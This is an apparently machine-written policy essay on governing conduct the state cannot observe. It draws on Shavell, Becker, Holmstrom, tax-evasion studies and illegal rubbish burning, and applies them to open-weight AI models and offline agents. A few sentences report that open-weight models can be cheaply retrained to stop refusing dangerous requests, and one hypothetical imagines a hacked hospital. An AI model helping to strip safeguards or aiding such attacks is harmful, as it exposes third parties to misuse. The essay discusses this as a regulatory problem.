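# Governing Conduct the State Cannot Observe, with the Cases of Open-Weight Models and Offline AI Agents

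## What it means for conduct to be out of the state's sight

Conduct is out of the state's sight when no public authority can find out what a person, a firm or a machine did, or could do so only by spending more money or restricting liberty more than it is willing to. "Conduct" means the act itself, as distinct from any harm that follows, and the two are often discovered at different times and by different people. For example, if someone pours solvent down a workshop drain unseen, people who drink from a well half a mile away may learn months later that it is contaminated, perhaps with no idea whose drain the solvent came from.

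Most regulation relies on someone observing conduct, such as an inspector, a traffic patrol or a tax auditor. Where observation fails, legislators can make whoever caused a harm pay for it afterwards, take a deposit beforehand, or require insurance and leave the checking to the insurer. They can also restrict the sale of something the act needs, or put duties on the banks and shops that a wrongdoer has to use. These methods are old, but two recent kinds of conduct raise the same problem: people running AI models on private computers, and AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) working on such computers with no company in between.

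### Why conduct goes unseen

Some conduct is physically hidden. An outsider has nothing to look at during a conversation in a parked car, an experiment in a cellar or a calculation inside a computer, so putting more inspectors on the street would not help the state observe such conduct.

Other conduct happens in the open, but watching it costs too much. A state could post officers along every country road to catch speeding drivers, but this would cost far more than the accidents do. Cameras cost less but intrude more on liberty, because they also record where every lawful driver went.

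The authorities could easily observe some conduct if the law let them. Federal agents in the United States pointed a thermal camera at a house in Oregon from a car in the street and detected heat from lamps used to grow cannabis. The Supreme Court ruled in *Kyllo v. United States* (2001) that this was a search and that the agents needed a warrant first. Without a warrant, such growing was again out of the state's sight, although the technology had made it easy to detect.

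The state may be unable to observe conduct because checking costs too much, the law restricts searches, or the conduct is physically hidden, and the choice of rule depends partly on which reason applies. If cost is the obstacle, a better sensor or random checks may be enough. Legal restrictions usually give way to specific, well-founded suspicion, so the authority needs some clue from outside the premises before it can look inside. When conduct is physically hidden, neither money nor a warrant helps until investigators know where to look. All three obstacles can apply at once. For example, a program running on a home computer can't be seen from the street, is expensive to check for across millions of homes, and is in a place the police can't search without good reason.

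### Observable by whom

Whether conduct is observable depends on who is observing it and how much money or effort that would take. One party may see every day what another cannot. A bank, for example, sees payments, and a company that rents out servers sees the traffic to and from them.

Shavell's (2008) survey of the economics of accident law, *Liability for Accidents*, shows that whether a liability rule works depends on what a court can observe. Under a negligence rule, which makes people pay for harm only if they took too little care, a court must observe the harm and how careful the injurer was, then work out how careful he should have been. Under strict liability, which makes people pay however careful they were, the court need only observe the harm, so the rule can still work when the injurer's level of care is hidden. Shavell also notes that victims often know how a harm came about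 when officials do not, and counts this in favour of letting victims sue. Where it takes state effort even to discover the harm, regulation or taxes may work better.

The standard everyday example is the insured driver. Suppose a careless driver has a 5% chance each year of a crash that costs other people 20,000 dollars, and spending 300 dollars on care (slower journeys, new tyres) cuts the chance to 2%. If the driver must pay for crashes himself, taking care lowers his expected yearly cost from 1,000 dollars to 700, including the 300 spent on care, so he takes it. Once a policy covers the whole loss, care costs him 300 dollars and saves him nothing. The insurer would charge careful drivers 400 dollars and careless ones 1,000 if it could tell them apart, but it cannot.

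Economists call this hidden action, meaning conduct that affects others but that the party setting the incentives cannot see. The loss of care that results is moral hazard. In Shavell's account, moral hazard disappears if the insurer can observe care, because the premium then depends on how careful the driver is. If the insurer cannot, the policy usually covers only part of the loss, which leaves the driver some reason to be careful, though typically less than would be best. In the example, care lowers the chance of the loss by only three percentage points, so the driver would have to bear more than 10,000 of the 20,000 himself before care was worth its cost to him.

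### The arithmetic of deterrence

A state can threaten a penalty for conduct it rarely sees. In the simplest account, which the economist Gary Becker put in its modern form in 1968, the threat deters an act when the chance of detection times the penalty exceeds the gain from the act, or *p* × *F* > *g*, where *p* is the chance of detection, *F* the penalty and *g* the gain.

Suppose an act is worth $10,000 to the person considering it, the penalty is $50,000, and the chance of detection is 5%. The expected penalty is 0.05 × $50,000 = $2,500, so the person expects to gain $7,500 by acting. To deter the act, the state can keep the penalty at $50,000 and raise the chance of detection above 20%, since 0.20 × $50,000 = $10,000, or keep the chance at 5% and raise the penalty above $200,000.

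In theory, then, the state can make up for weak monitoring with harsher penalties, and raising a penalty in a statute is much cheaper than hiring inspectors. But the penalty has to exceed *g*/*p*, the gain from the violation divided by the chance of detection, and that figure rises quickly as conduct becomes harder to observe. For a gain of $10,000, it is $1 million if the chance of detection is 1% and $10 million if the chance is one in a thousand. If there is no chance of detection, no penalty is large enough.

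Accident law has a similar formula. If an injurer pays for only a fraction *q* of the harms he causes, because victims often cannot trace him, Shavell's remedy is to raise damages to 1/*q* times the harm. A harm of 10,000 and a one-in-twenty chance of liability again give 200,000. Damages scaled to the harm still allow an act that benefits the person more than it harms everyone else, whereas a penalty scaled to the gain is meant to stop the act altogether. Whoever drafts a rule has to choose between these aims.

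Penalties cannot increase indefinitely, for several reasons. The most obvious is that people run out of money. Someone with $30,000 and a 5% chance of being caught faces an expected loss of $1,500 whether the fine is $200,000 or $200 million. Prison can add to the penalty, but only up to a lifetime.

Very high penalties also leave little room to punish worse conduct more severely. If a small fraud already carries the maximum penalty, the offender faces no additional punishment for committing a large one or destroying the evidence.

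Larger penalties also make wrongful punishment more harmful. If one lawful operator in a thousand is wrongly fined 200,000 dollars, every lawful operator faces an expected cost of 200 dollars, and some will give up a useful activity to avoid it. Shavell notes a related effect in accident law, where damages that exceed the harm can lead people to take excessive care if courts sometimes misjudge how careful they were. Many legal systems also limit severity on principle. The United States Constitution bars excessive fines, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires that penalties not be disproportionate to the offence. Even without such a limit, a jury may decline to convict if it finds the sentence monstrous, which further reduces the low chance of punishment that the severity was meant to make up for.

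The formula has a further weakness because behaviour depends on what the person believes *p* to be. Someone who is sure that nobody will ever know has no reason to consider the size of the fine.

### Open-weight models and offline agents

An AI model of the kind behind a chatbot is a large file of numbers, called weights, which its developer sets by training. To run the model, a processor uses the weights to compute new text from the text it is given. Who can observe a model's use depends mostly on whose processor runs it.

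A closed model stays on servers the developer controls. Users send it requests over the internet, normally through an account, so the developer can log or refuse any request, suspend the account, or quickly replace the model.

An open-weight model is one whose files anyone can download. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, publishes DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as 52 files totalling about 510 gigabytes. Users load the files with freely available software and run the model on their own chips. No request has to leave the machine, so there is no log unless the user keeps one, and there is no account to suspend. The developer cannot withdraw the model either, because removing the files from the download site only stops new downloads there. People who already have copies can still use, duplicate and share them. A licence may forbid certain uses, but it does not alert anyone to a breach. Users can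 also retrain the model, for example so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests.

Releasing a model's weights falls short of making it open source, which would also mean publishing how the model was made. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the account of training data that the standard definition of open source requires. That matters to people who want to study a model, but whether its use can be observed depends on whether the weights can be downloaded and where the model runs. Many people use open-weight models through hosting companies, which can log requests just as a closed developer can. Use is out of sight when the model runs on the user's own hardware.

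Most people who run open-weight models on their own hardware have ordinary reasons. The web-development firm Caktus Group serves two such models over a private network from a workstation with two graphics cards. *How Caktus Runs and Uses Local Models* (McNulty and Copeland, 2026) explains that a coding agent may send some or all of a client's code to a cloud provider, which some clients do not allow. The firm can monitor its models, but neither their developers nor the state can, so the setup that keeps a client's code confidential would hide misuse equally well.

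An agent is a model that uses tools in a loop. Software gives the model a goal, the model writes a command, and the software runs the command and returns the result so the model can write the next one. The loop can repeat hundreds of times without a person approving any step. An offline agent runs both the model and the loop on hardware the user controls, so no provider can watch or stop it. Many other agents run the loop on the user's laptop but send every request for the model's next step to a developer's server, so the developer can observe them and cut them off.

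An "offline" agent may still be connected to the internet. It can send email, log in to websites and move money, and the mail host, the website and the bank each see their own part of that activity. The instructions it received and the steps in between stay on the user's machine. A model can also run without a connection and not be an agent, because it only answers questions. Mozilla describes one such model, which farmers in East Africa use to diagnose diseased cassava leaves on a phone that has no signal.

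### How capable the unwatched models are

Private use of open-weight models matters more because these models are months, not years, behind closed ones. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), a newsletter from a research group that measures AI progress, put the average lag since January 2026 at four months on the group's general capability index, roughly the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch AI had measured a lag of three months.

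The newest estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones is from 3 December 2026. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) found the day a publicly available closed model first reached the scores of the leading open-weight models. The best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, so the lag behind the best existing model is probably longer.

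The lag also depends on the test. Developers can tune a model to public benchmarks, and *how far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post analyzing 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. On cybersecurity tasks, Barry puts the lag at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and the UK's AI Security Institute found four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

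The largest open-weight models need expensive machines, but smaller ones can run on a single consumer graphics card. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that one top gaming card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, priced at under 2,500 dollars, could run models as good as the world's best from six to twelve months earlier. It added that small models are more often optimised for particular benchmarks, so the real lag might be somewhat longer.

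Newer models point to the short end of that range. In August 2026 the Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen3.8-27B, which has 27 billion parameters. At the usual two bytes per parameter, it would take up 54 gigabytes, too much for the RTX 5090's 32. Quantization to half a byte per parameter shrinks the weights to about 13.5 gigabytes, which leaves memory for running the model. 智东西's *刚刚，阿里Qwen3.8-27B开源！家用显卡可跑，能看图看视频* (2026) reported that it beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released six months earlier, on some tests, including one of programming and one of computer use. Its score of 52 was one point below that of a DeepSeek model with 1.7 trillion parameters, according to Willison's *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* (2026).

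Small models are uneven, though. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) compared an earlier 27-billion-parameter Qwen with GPT-5 at its medium setting. The small model did much worse on factual knowledge and on avoiding invented answers, but better on agent tasks, where it scored 55 to GPT-5's 46. Ellis (2026) wrote in June, in *Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool*, that after months of using such models in a software business he still could not trust them unsupervised. They fell into endless loops and made things up, especially when compressed to fit a consumer graphics card.

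Even so, the hardware needed to run agents has dropped quickly. A speaker in a talk published by AI Engineer recalled that the first local model able to drive the coding agent Claude Code, in mid-2025, took at least four RTX 3090 cards or one professional card. A single 3090 now runs a better model. Axel Labs' *Unmodified 748B DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on one RTX 4090* (2026) documents a much larger model, with 748 billion parameters, writing about 79 tokens (word fragments) a second on a machine with one active gaming card. That machine also had a server processor, and the model took up 468 gibibytes of main memory, many times what a home computer holds.

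## First step: find what can be seen around the hidden act

Most hidden acts are connected to things that people can observe. Nobody saw the solvent go down the workshop drain, but a dealer sold it, the yard smelt of it for a day, a well became contaminated, and the workshop is still at the same address. Before choosing a rule, a legislator should list what people can observe around the act, because each tool depends on something on that list.

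### Six stages and four questions

The list has six stages: the inputs the act needs, the helpers who provide a service along the way, the act itself, the traces it leaves, the harm, and the person responsible. The same four questions apply to each. Who can see it, and at what cost? How many parties hold it, given that a regulator can deal with three factories but not with every kitchen? Could a person blocked at this stage use a substitute? Can the authorities see it in time to stop the act, or at least while they can still find the culprit and collect from him?

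The answers indicate which tools could work. If people can see the harm and trace it to someone, the law can make that person pay for it or post a bond that is forfeited if the harm occurs. If an input has few sellers and no substitute, the state can limit it or charge for it. If the act depends on someone else's service, that provider can act as a gatekeeper, the term *Gatekeepers* (Kraakman, 1986) uses for private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation. If people have a lasting identity and want to keep dealing with others, concern for their reputation can restrain them. Traces seldom justify a penalty by themselves, but they can give an authority the specific suspicion it needs for a search.

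The timing of intervention also matters. Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, distinguishes intervention before an act, after the act, and after harm. If the state knows much less than private parties about how dangerous their conduct is, he favours waiting, since harm is evidence of danger. If culprits are hard to identify or too poor to pay, he favours acting early. For example, it is difficult to catch someone polluting a reservoir, but a fence is cheap. Hidden conduct often involves both problems, so the two considerations conflict.

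Shavell also shows how much it helps to see the act and not only the harm. Suppose an act is worth 50 to someone and has a 10% chance of causing harm of 1,000. If he pays only when harm occurs, the threat deters him only if he owns at least 500, because 10% of 500 is 50. If the state can see the act and fine him 100 every time, the fine deters him as long as he owns at least 50. This is one reason fire regulators check for sprinklers, which stay in place and are easy to inspect, but mostly do not regulate the amount of wood in a hotel's basement.

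### What a partial signal is worth

Often the list yields only clues. Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, worked out when a clue is worth using. In his model one party sets the terms for another, whose action *a* he cannot see. Both see an outcome *x*, which depends on the action and on luck. If pay depends on *x* alone, the person acting has to carry some of the luck. Now suppose both parties can also see a signal *y*. Holmstrom proved that the signal is worthless if, and only if,

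*f*(*x*, *y*; *a*) = *g*(*x*, *y*) × *h*(*x*; *a*)

Here *f* is the probability of seeing that outcome together with that signal, given the action. On the right-hand side, the action appears only in *h*, which does not contain the signal, so once you know the outcome, the chance of the signal no longer depends on what the person did. When the equation does not hold, the signal is informative, and some contract that uses it leaves both parties better off. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb state the rule that a signal has value if and only if it affects the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is under one action than under another.

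The insured driver from the previous section illustrates the gain. His crash is 2.5 times as likely if he is careless (5% a year against 2%). Suppose the tyres are worn in 60% of careless drivers' crashes but only 10% of careful drivers', and an investigator checks them after a crash. A crash on worn tyres is 15 times as likely if the driver is careless (3% a year against 0.2%), while a crash on good tyres is barely more likely (2% against 1.8%). Checking the colour of the car would not help, because the ratio would stay at 2.5.

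Without the tyre check, the driver gained from taking care only if they bore more than 10,000 dollars of the cost of every crash. With it, the insurer can cover crashes on good tyres in full and leave the driver to pay about 10,800 dollars of the cost of any crash on worn ones. The driver still gains from taking care, and a careful driver now faces a 0.2% chance of a large loss instead of a 2% chance.

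Signals about luck matter as much as signals about conduct. In Holmstrom's example, a repairman's machine can fail because of a part he maintains or a part he does not. Knowing which part failed improves the contract, because he should be paid more when the failure was outside his control.

The principle supports some very cheap forms of checking. A noisy signal can still be informative, and so can checks made only after bad outcomes, as with the tyres, or only on randomly chosen cases.

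Holmstrom's result supports less than people sometimes think. He assumes the signal is free and does not say how valuable it is. It can't be worth more than seeing the action itself, which is occasionally worth almost nothing. A camera in every home would be informative, but the model does not account for the loss of liberty. Both parties must also see the signal, so a tip that the police cannot disclose does not qualify. The contract should respond in proportion to the strength of the inference, so a weak signal justifies a small adjustment, not a conviction.

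Harris and Raviv (1979) showed that monitoring adds nothing when the person acting is indifferent to risk, because letting him bear the whole outcome already gives him the right incentive. That works only if he can pay for the worst outcome, and many people who could do serious harm cannot.

Signals can also distort behaviour. Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), describes his move from models narrowly about pay for performance to models in which employees have several tasks. When pay depends on the one task that leaves a signal, people take effort away from the others. A driver whose insurance cover depends on his tyres will buy good tyres, but may keep reading his phone while driving.

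### What happened when someone else could see the income

Income tax offers a large test of how much a second observer matters. Tax authorities can't watch people earn, but employers know what they pay and banks know what interest they credit, and in Denmark both report this directly to the state. The authority learns of other income, such as much of what the self-employed earn, only from the taxpayer's own return.

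For *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011), the Danish tax authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half of a representative sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers. They had evaded tax on about 0.3% of the income that third parties reported and about 42% of the income that only they reported. Because third parties report most Danish income, overall evasion was only about 2%.

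This comparison was not randomised. People with self-reported income are more often self-employed, and they may differ in other ways. The auditors also probably missed some cash income, which would make the true gap wider. But the randomised part of the study supports the same conclusion. Past audits and threatening letters raised self-reported income and had no effect on income reported by third parties, as one would expect if almost none of the latter needed correcting. Many Danes were willing to cheat, but they were mostly unable to when someone else had already reported the figure.

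Denmark still relied on observation, but by the parties who pay the income and so see it anyway. An employer also usually has little reason to lie, since understating a wage understates the employer's costs and raises the tax on its profits.

Sometimes, though, the observer gains by not reporting. In Norway, employers and employees can agree to leave part of a wage off the books and share the tax they save. *Collusive tax evasion by employers and employees* reports a field experiment among 2,462 Norwegian firms, in which inspectors audited randomly chosen firms on site. The audited firms then raised their reported wages by 18% relative to the control group, and the effect was stronger in firms with few employees. The state still had to visit some workplaces itself to keep employers reporting honestly.

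Reporting also has to cost the reporter little. *Bearing the burden*, by Kotakorpi, Nurminen and Miettinen, found that 28% of sellers in an experimental market were truthful when only sellers reported their sales. The share rose to 88% when buyers also reported at no cost to themselves, but only to 64% when reporting cost the buyers something.

### Filling in the list: a household that burns its rubbish

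For decades, Minnesota law has barred most households from burning their rubbish. Yet in a 2010 telephone survey of 897 people, 33% of rural residents said they did so at least sometimes (Zenith Research Group, *Garbage Burning in Rural Minnesota*, 2010). The burning takes place on private land, often far from a road.

| Stage | Who can see it | How many hold it, and substitutes | In time? | What it allows |
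|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs: rubbish, a drum or pit | The household | Every home; anything that holds a fire will do | Yes | Very little |
| Helpers | Nobody, as burning needs none | None | No | No gatekeeping |
| The act | The household, sometimes a neighbour | One household | Only while the fire burns | Informants |
| Traces: smoke, smell, ash | Neighbours, inspectors, sensors | One property | Smoke for hours, ash for longer | An inspection |
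| Harm: dioxin in food | Laboratories | Many sources, mixed together | Years late | Neither liability nor bonds |
| Harm: a fire that spreads | Everyone nearby | Usually one source | At once | Liability |
| Person responsible | Anyone who can look up the owner | One fixed address | Yes | Fines, perhaps reputation |

The state cannot control illegal burning through its inputs, because burning equipment is easy to improvise or replace. *Illegal Burning*, an article from the Minnesota Department of Natural Resources, follows a conservation officer who found a burner made from a clothes-dryer drum with ventilation holes shot through it. Of the people in the survey who burned, 63% used a barrel and 29% a fire pit, so a ban on barrels would move many barrel users to pits.

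Only some of the harm from a burn barrel can be traced to its source. Dioxin from the fire, which causes cancer, settles on plants that livestock eat, and the Minnesota Pollution Control Agency attributes over 90% of human uptake to meat and dairy products, so no one who falls ill could trace the illness to a particular barrel. If the fire spreads to a neighbour's barn, however, an ordinary lawsuit may be enough.

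Inspectors can still look for traces. The conservation officer found melted plastic and a hose nozzle in the ashes at a tidy lakeside cabin, and most of the tips that reach one state inspector come by phone, often from neighbours who want to stay anonymous. Some Polish authorities have made this more systematic. The province of Małopolskie launched a free app for anonymous reports, which Poland's state auditor, NIK, praised in *Classless boilers keep poisoning the air*. In Szczecin, a drone with sensors for soot and other pollutants locates the chimney and the municipal police then inspect the house, according to the city's *Ecological patrol*. However, the city reported that most of its first 77 inspections found nothing wrong, partly because a heater that is just starting up can smoke as if it were burning waste. Smoke is informative in Holmstrom's sense, so it justifies an inspection,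 but it is too unreliable to justify a fine.

Fines are a weak deterrent. A household that pays 30 dollars a month for collection could save 360 dollars a year by burning all its garbage. Minnesota's fines for burning seldom exceed 2,000 dollars, so the yearly chance of a fine would have to be above 18% to deter a household that cared only about money. In the survey, 64% of those who burned thought it was allowed where they lived, so the size of the fine does not affect their decision. Reputation is also a weak deterrent, because 62% of all respondents said that burning was not a problem in their area.

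The remaining option is to reduce what people gain by burning. Officials in two Minnesota counties set up drop-off sites and spread the cost over everyone through a modest tax or fee. A household there has already paid, so burning saves it no money. The state's coordinator on illegal burning says people stop once disposal is convenient and affordable. The survey gives this some support, since 17% of households with a collection service burned at least sometimes, against 42% of those that took their rubbish to a site. Households choose their own service, though, so part of the gap may reflect who signs up. When interviewers asked burners what would make them stop, 18% said cheaper collection, 18% said having a service at all, 3% said legal trouble, and 41% said nothing would.

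### Removing the watching, or moving it

The prepaid drop-off site and the telephone tip line both spare the state from watching back yards. Prepaying removes the need for observation, at least for people who burn waste to save money, because it works even if nobody learns what they did. The reservoir fence also works without observation. The tip line relies on neighbours to observe, just as Danish wage reporting relies on employers.

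A legislator who shifts monitoring from the state to someone else has to ask the same questions about the new observer as about an inspector: what the observer can see, what they lose by reporting, whether they gain more by staying silent, and who checks them. The monitoring is also no less intrusive, since a neighbour or a firm with access to the records still sees what the state would have seen. *The New Gatekeepers* examines firms that the state requires to inspect and punish their business partners, and concludes that a badly designed scheme creates a large area of unaccountable authority.

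Many tools remove some of the need to observe the conduct and shift the rest of the watching to someone else. Under strict liability, for example, a court doesn't have to judge how careful someone was, but somebody must still notice the harm and trace it. Assessing a tool therefore means identifying what no longer needs to be observed and who must observe the rest.

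## Making people pay for harm afterwards

Liability makes whoever caused a harm pay for it once it has happened. Under strict liability, the people who drank from the contaminated well would only have to show that the solvent came from the workshop. They could collect damages even if nobody learned who poured it away, or when. A workshop owner who expects to pay has a reason to store solvent safely while nobody is watching.

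### Four considerations

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, named four considerations that determine whether a society is better off making people pay for harm or regulating their conduct: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay, whether the injurer would be sued, and what the system costs to run.

Liability lets the people engaged in an activity choose their own precautions, so it works well when they understand the risk better than an official would. An official needs to know what each precaution costs and how much it helps to write a good safety rule, while a court applying strict liability only has to measure the harm. Liability loses this advantage when the state understands the risk better, for example when only a laboratory can establish a chemical's dangers.

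Damages, like fines, cannot take more than a person owns. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) examines what economists call judgment-proof injurers, those who could not pay in full for the harm they might cause.

An injurer may also escape a suit because the victims cannot trace the harm, because it appears only years later, or because each victim loses too little to bother suing. For example, people who fall ill from the dioxin released by a burn barrel in Minnesota will not sue its owner.

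Courts act only when harm occurs, whereas a state has to pay its inspectors every year, so relying on courts saves a great deal of money when accidents are rare. But each case is expensive. Shavell (2000), in *Economic Analysis of Law*, estimated that delivering a dollar to a victim takes more than a dollar in legal costs.

When the state cannot observe conduct, the injurer knows more about it than the state does, which favours liability. But whatever hides the conduct often hides the injurer too, so many suits are never brought. Shavell thinks societies mostly choose sensibly between liability and regulation, leaving ordinary accidents mainly to liability and directly regulating serious hazards to health and the environment.

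### Why strict liability suits hidden conduct

Under a negligence rule, the court has to establish what the defendant did before the harm occurred. If a fire spreads from a workshop at night, the neighbour has to show how the owner stored his oily rags and whether he checked the heater. Under strict liability, the neighbour only has to show that the fire began in the workshop.

Some precautions leave no evidence for a court to examine afterwards. Shavell's example is how often a driver looks in the rear-view mirror. A court cannot make this part of the legal standard, so a driver under a negligence rule has no legal reason to look. A driver who must pay for every crash he causes does have a reason, because looking makes a crash less likely. He also has a reason to drive less, since each mile carries some risk. Under negligence, a driver who meets the standard of care pays nothing however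 many miles he covers.

Strict liability has drawbacks too. There may be more claims to settle, because every accident gives someone a claim. Victims who expect full compensation also have less reason to protect themselves. Courts can refuse damages to careless victims, but then they have to find out how careful the victim was, which brings back part of the problem strict liability avoided.

### A worked example

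Suppose a firm keeps chemicals in a tank, and a leak would cause its neighbours 1,000,000 dollars of harm. Checking the seals every night costs 30,000 dollars a year and cuts the yearly chance of a leak from 10% to 2%. Nobody outside the firm can tell whether anyone checks. Only a quarter of leaks lead to a successful lawsuit, because the neighbours often cannot trace the contamination.

The checks cost 30,000 dollars a year and prevent 8% × 1,000,000 = 80,000 dollars of expected harm, so they are well worth doing. But the firm pays for only a quarter of the leaks it causes, so the checks save it only 20,000 dollars. It skips them, even if it could pay every judgment.

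Shavell's remedy for injurers who often escape liability is to raise damages to 1/*q* times the harm, which here means multiplying them by four. A firm that loses a suit then owes 4,000,000 dollars, so the checks save it 8% × 25% × 4,000,000 = 80,000 dollars, the same amount they save the neighbours. However, a firm can't lose more than it owns. The checks save a firm with assets *A* at most 8% × 25% × *A*, or 2% of *A*, so they can save it 30,000 dollars only if it has at least 1,500,000 dollars in assets.

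| What the firm can pay | Yearly saving with damages of 1,000,000 | Yearly saving with damages of 4,000,000 | Does it check the seals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000,000 or more | 20,000 | 80,000 | Only with the higher damages |
| 1,500,000 | 20,000 | 30,000 | Breaks even with the higher damages |
| 600,000 | 12,000 | 12,000 | No |

Raising damages has no effect on the firm with 600,000 dollars. Liability also doesn't discourage it from running the tank in the first place. If it skips the checks, it expects to pay 10% × 25% × 600,000 = 15,000 dollars a year, while its neighbours expect to lose 100,000. It will stay in business even if the tank earns it only 20,000 a year.

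The multiplier also depends on the share of leaks that lead to a successful suit, which courts rarely know because untraced leaks go uncounted. If half of all leaks led to a successful suit and courts still multiplied damages by four, firms would pay, on average, twice the harm they caused. Shavell therefore supports higher damages for people who are likely to escape liability, such as a firm that dumps toxic waste at night, but not for someone who causes harm in plain view.

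Shavell points out in his paper on judgment-proof injurers that negligence gives a firm more reason to take care than strict liability does, because a careful firm pays nothing under negligence, while under strict liability care only makes it less likely to pay. In the example, if a court could see whether the firm checked its seals, a careless firm would pay 10% × 25% × *A* on average and a careful one nothing. The checks would then be worth their cost to any firm with at least 1,200,000 dollars, compared with 1,500,000 under strict liability.

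But the firm's conduct is hidden. If courts recognised carelessness in only half of the cases that reached them, the firm would need 2,400,000 dollars before the checks paid for themselves. In this example, negligence deters better than strict liability only if courts recognise carelessness more than 80% of the time.

### Ways round an empty pocket

A state could let only wealthy firms run tanks. Shavell objects that this would exclude too many firms. For example, a chemical plant might cause losses of several million dollars but have expected losses of only about $100,000. An owner who could easily pay the $100,000 should perhaps be allowed to run the plant, even without $2 million.

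Alternatively, the state could charge in advance for the expected harm, a much smaller sum than the harm itself. The firm with 600,000 dollars could pay 20,000 a year if it checked its seals and 100,000 if it did not. But the state cannot choose the right charge without seeing whether the firm checks, so this remedy fails when care is hidden. The threat of prison also works on people who have no money, provided the police can find them. Compulsory insurance and bonds secure the money before anyone gets hurt.

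Courts can also make a second party pay, if that party has money and some influence over the one that caused the harm. Employers are liable for harm caused by their employees, and contractors are sometimes liable for harm caused by their subcontractors. Shavell's two main reasons for the practice are that the second party often understands the risk better and that its assets are also at stake.

*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) measured how subsidiaries' pollution changed when it became harder to hold their parent companies liable for the cleanup. Federal appeals courts had disagreed about when parents were liable until the US Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Bestfoods* in 1998. The ruling therefore strengthened protection for parents in some parts of the country and left it unchanged in others. The paper compared the subsidiaries of both groups before and after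 the ruling. Toxic emissions rose by 5% to 9% at subsidiaries whose parents gained protection.

The subsidiaries cut their spending on pollution controls, and Akey and Appel found no evidence that they changed how much they produced. The increase in pollution came from the less solvent subsidiaries, as the theory predicts, since a subsidiary that can pay for its own clean-up has its own reason to be careful. The effect was modest, at 5% to 9%, but the subsidiaries were still liable and environmental regulators could still act against them. The effect could be larger where the parent's liability is the only deterrent.

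The later *Apex Oil* decision (2008) had the opposite effect. It made it harder for companies to shed certain clean-up duties in bankruptcy, which left less for their creditors and so gave creditors a reason to put pressure on the firms. *Environmental Liabilities, Creditors, and Corporate Pollution* (2022) reports that lenders then charged the affected firms more for loans, and that firms near bankruptcy released less of the chemicals the ruling covered.

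### When the culprit is one of a group

Sometimes a court knows that someone in a certain group caused a harm, but not which member did. Traditionally, a defendant pays only if he more likely than not caused the harm. Suppose ten people near a factory develop a cancer each year, eight from other causes and two because of the factory. For each patient, there is a 20% chance that the factory is responsible, so the factory never pays.

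Courts have sometimes made defendants pay in proportion to the probability that they caused the harm instead. The factory would then pay 20% of each of the ten patients' losses, the same as paying two of them in full, and would have the right incentive to take care. If several firms sold the same harmful drug, a court can use their market shares as the probabilities. But Shavell notes that a firm with a safer version then pays as much per sale as the others.

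Dividing the bill for harm among a group can weaken each member's incentive to prevent it if the members cause the harm together. Suppose ten farms drain into a lake, each tonne of fertiliser that reaches it does 1,000 dollars of harm, and a farm can keep a tonne out for 400 dollars. If the farms share the bill equally, a farm that spends the 400 dollars saves itself only 100, so it has no financial reason to do so.

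In 1988 the economist Kathleen Segerson proposed making every polluter face the whole charge. The state sets a target for pollution in the lake, say 50 tonnes a year, and measures only the total, so no inspector has to visit a field. Each farm pays 1,000 dollars for every tonne above the target and receives 1,000 for every tonne below it. Keeping one tonne out saves or earns a farm 1,000 dollars whatever its neighbours do, so it spends the 400 dollars needed to do it. Segerson also considered a fixed penalty that every polluter pays whenever the total exceeds the target.

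But the payments no longer match the harm. If a wet spring washes 60 tonnes into the lake, each farm owes 10,000 dollars, however careful it was, and the state collects 100,000 dollars for 10,000 dollars of excess harm.

This is much worse in large groups. With 5,000 farms, the state would collect 50 million dollars for the same ten tonnes. If it reduced the charge so that the total collected matched the harm, each farm would again have almost no reason to act. A farmer who adds 20 kilograms to a large lake may also doubt that the instruments will detect it. Under the fixed penalty, he can be nearly sure that his own fertiliser will not determine whether the total exceeds the target.

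Small groups can collude. If the ten farms act together, each tonne they cut below the target earns the group 10,000 dollars but prevents only 1,000 dollars of damage to the lake. They would gain by spending 9,000 dollars to cut that tonne, at the state's expense. The state could stop paying for reductions below the target, but farms would then have less reason to make them.

Segerson's charge suits a group whose members the state can list and whose total harm it can measure, such as ten farms around a lake. It does not suit the people who have downloaded an open-weight model, because nobody has a full list of them and many live abroad.

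### Who could pay for harm done with an open-weight model

Suppose someone uses an open-weight model at home to break into a hospital's computers, costing the hospital $1 million. A court might consider claims against the user, whoever modified the model to make it help, the site that hosted the files, or the developer that trained it.

The user chose to commit the harmful act and is already liable under ordinary law. He is also the hardest party to find, since any log of the model's activity is on his own machine. If the police find him, he may own too little to pay for the harm.

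Modifying a model takes little money or skill. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites experiments in which researchers undid a model's safety training with ten examples, for less than 20 cents. The person who does this and posts the result may be an anonymous hobbyist with no more money than the user. Liability is a stronger threat to a company that sells modified models, because the company has an address, a reputation and assets.

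Hosts are easier to find. A company that runs the model on its own servers can see requests and refuse them, so it could reasonably be held responsible for some of what it sees. The operator of a download site can see only that someone took a copy. Hugging Face, the largest such site, had more than two million public models by 2025, according to Gomes, and could not study each one closely.

The developer is usually known, often rich, and knows more about the model than anyone else. Both of Shavell's reasons for making a second party pay apply to it, but its influence ends at release. Liability can therefore affect only what the developer does beforehand: which data it trains on, how thoroughly it tests the model, and whether it releases the weights.

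### A model bill and a European directive

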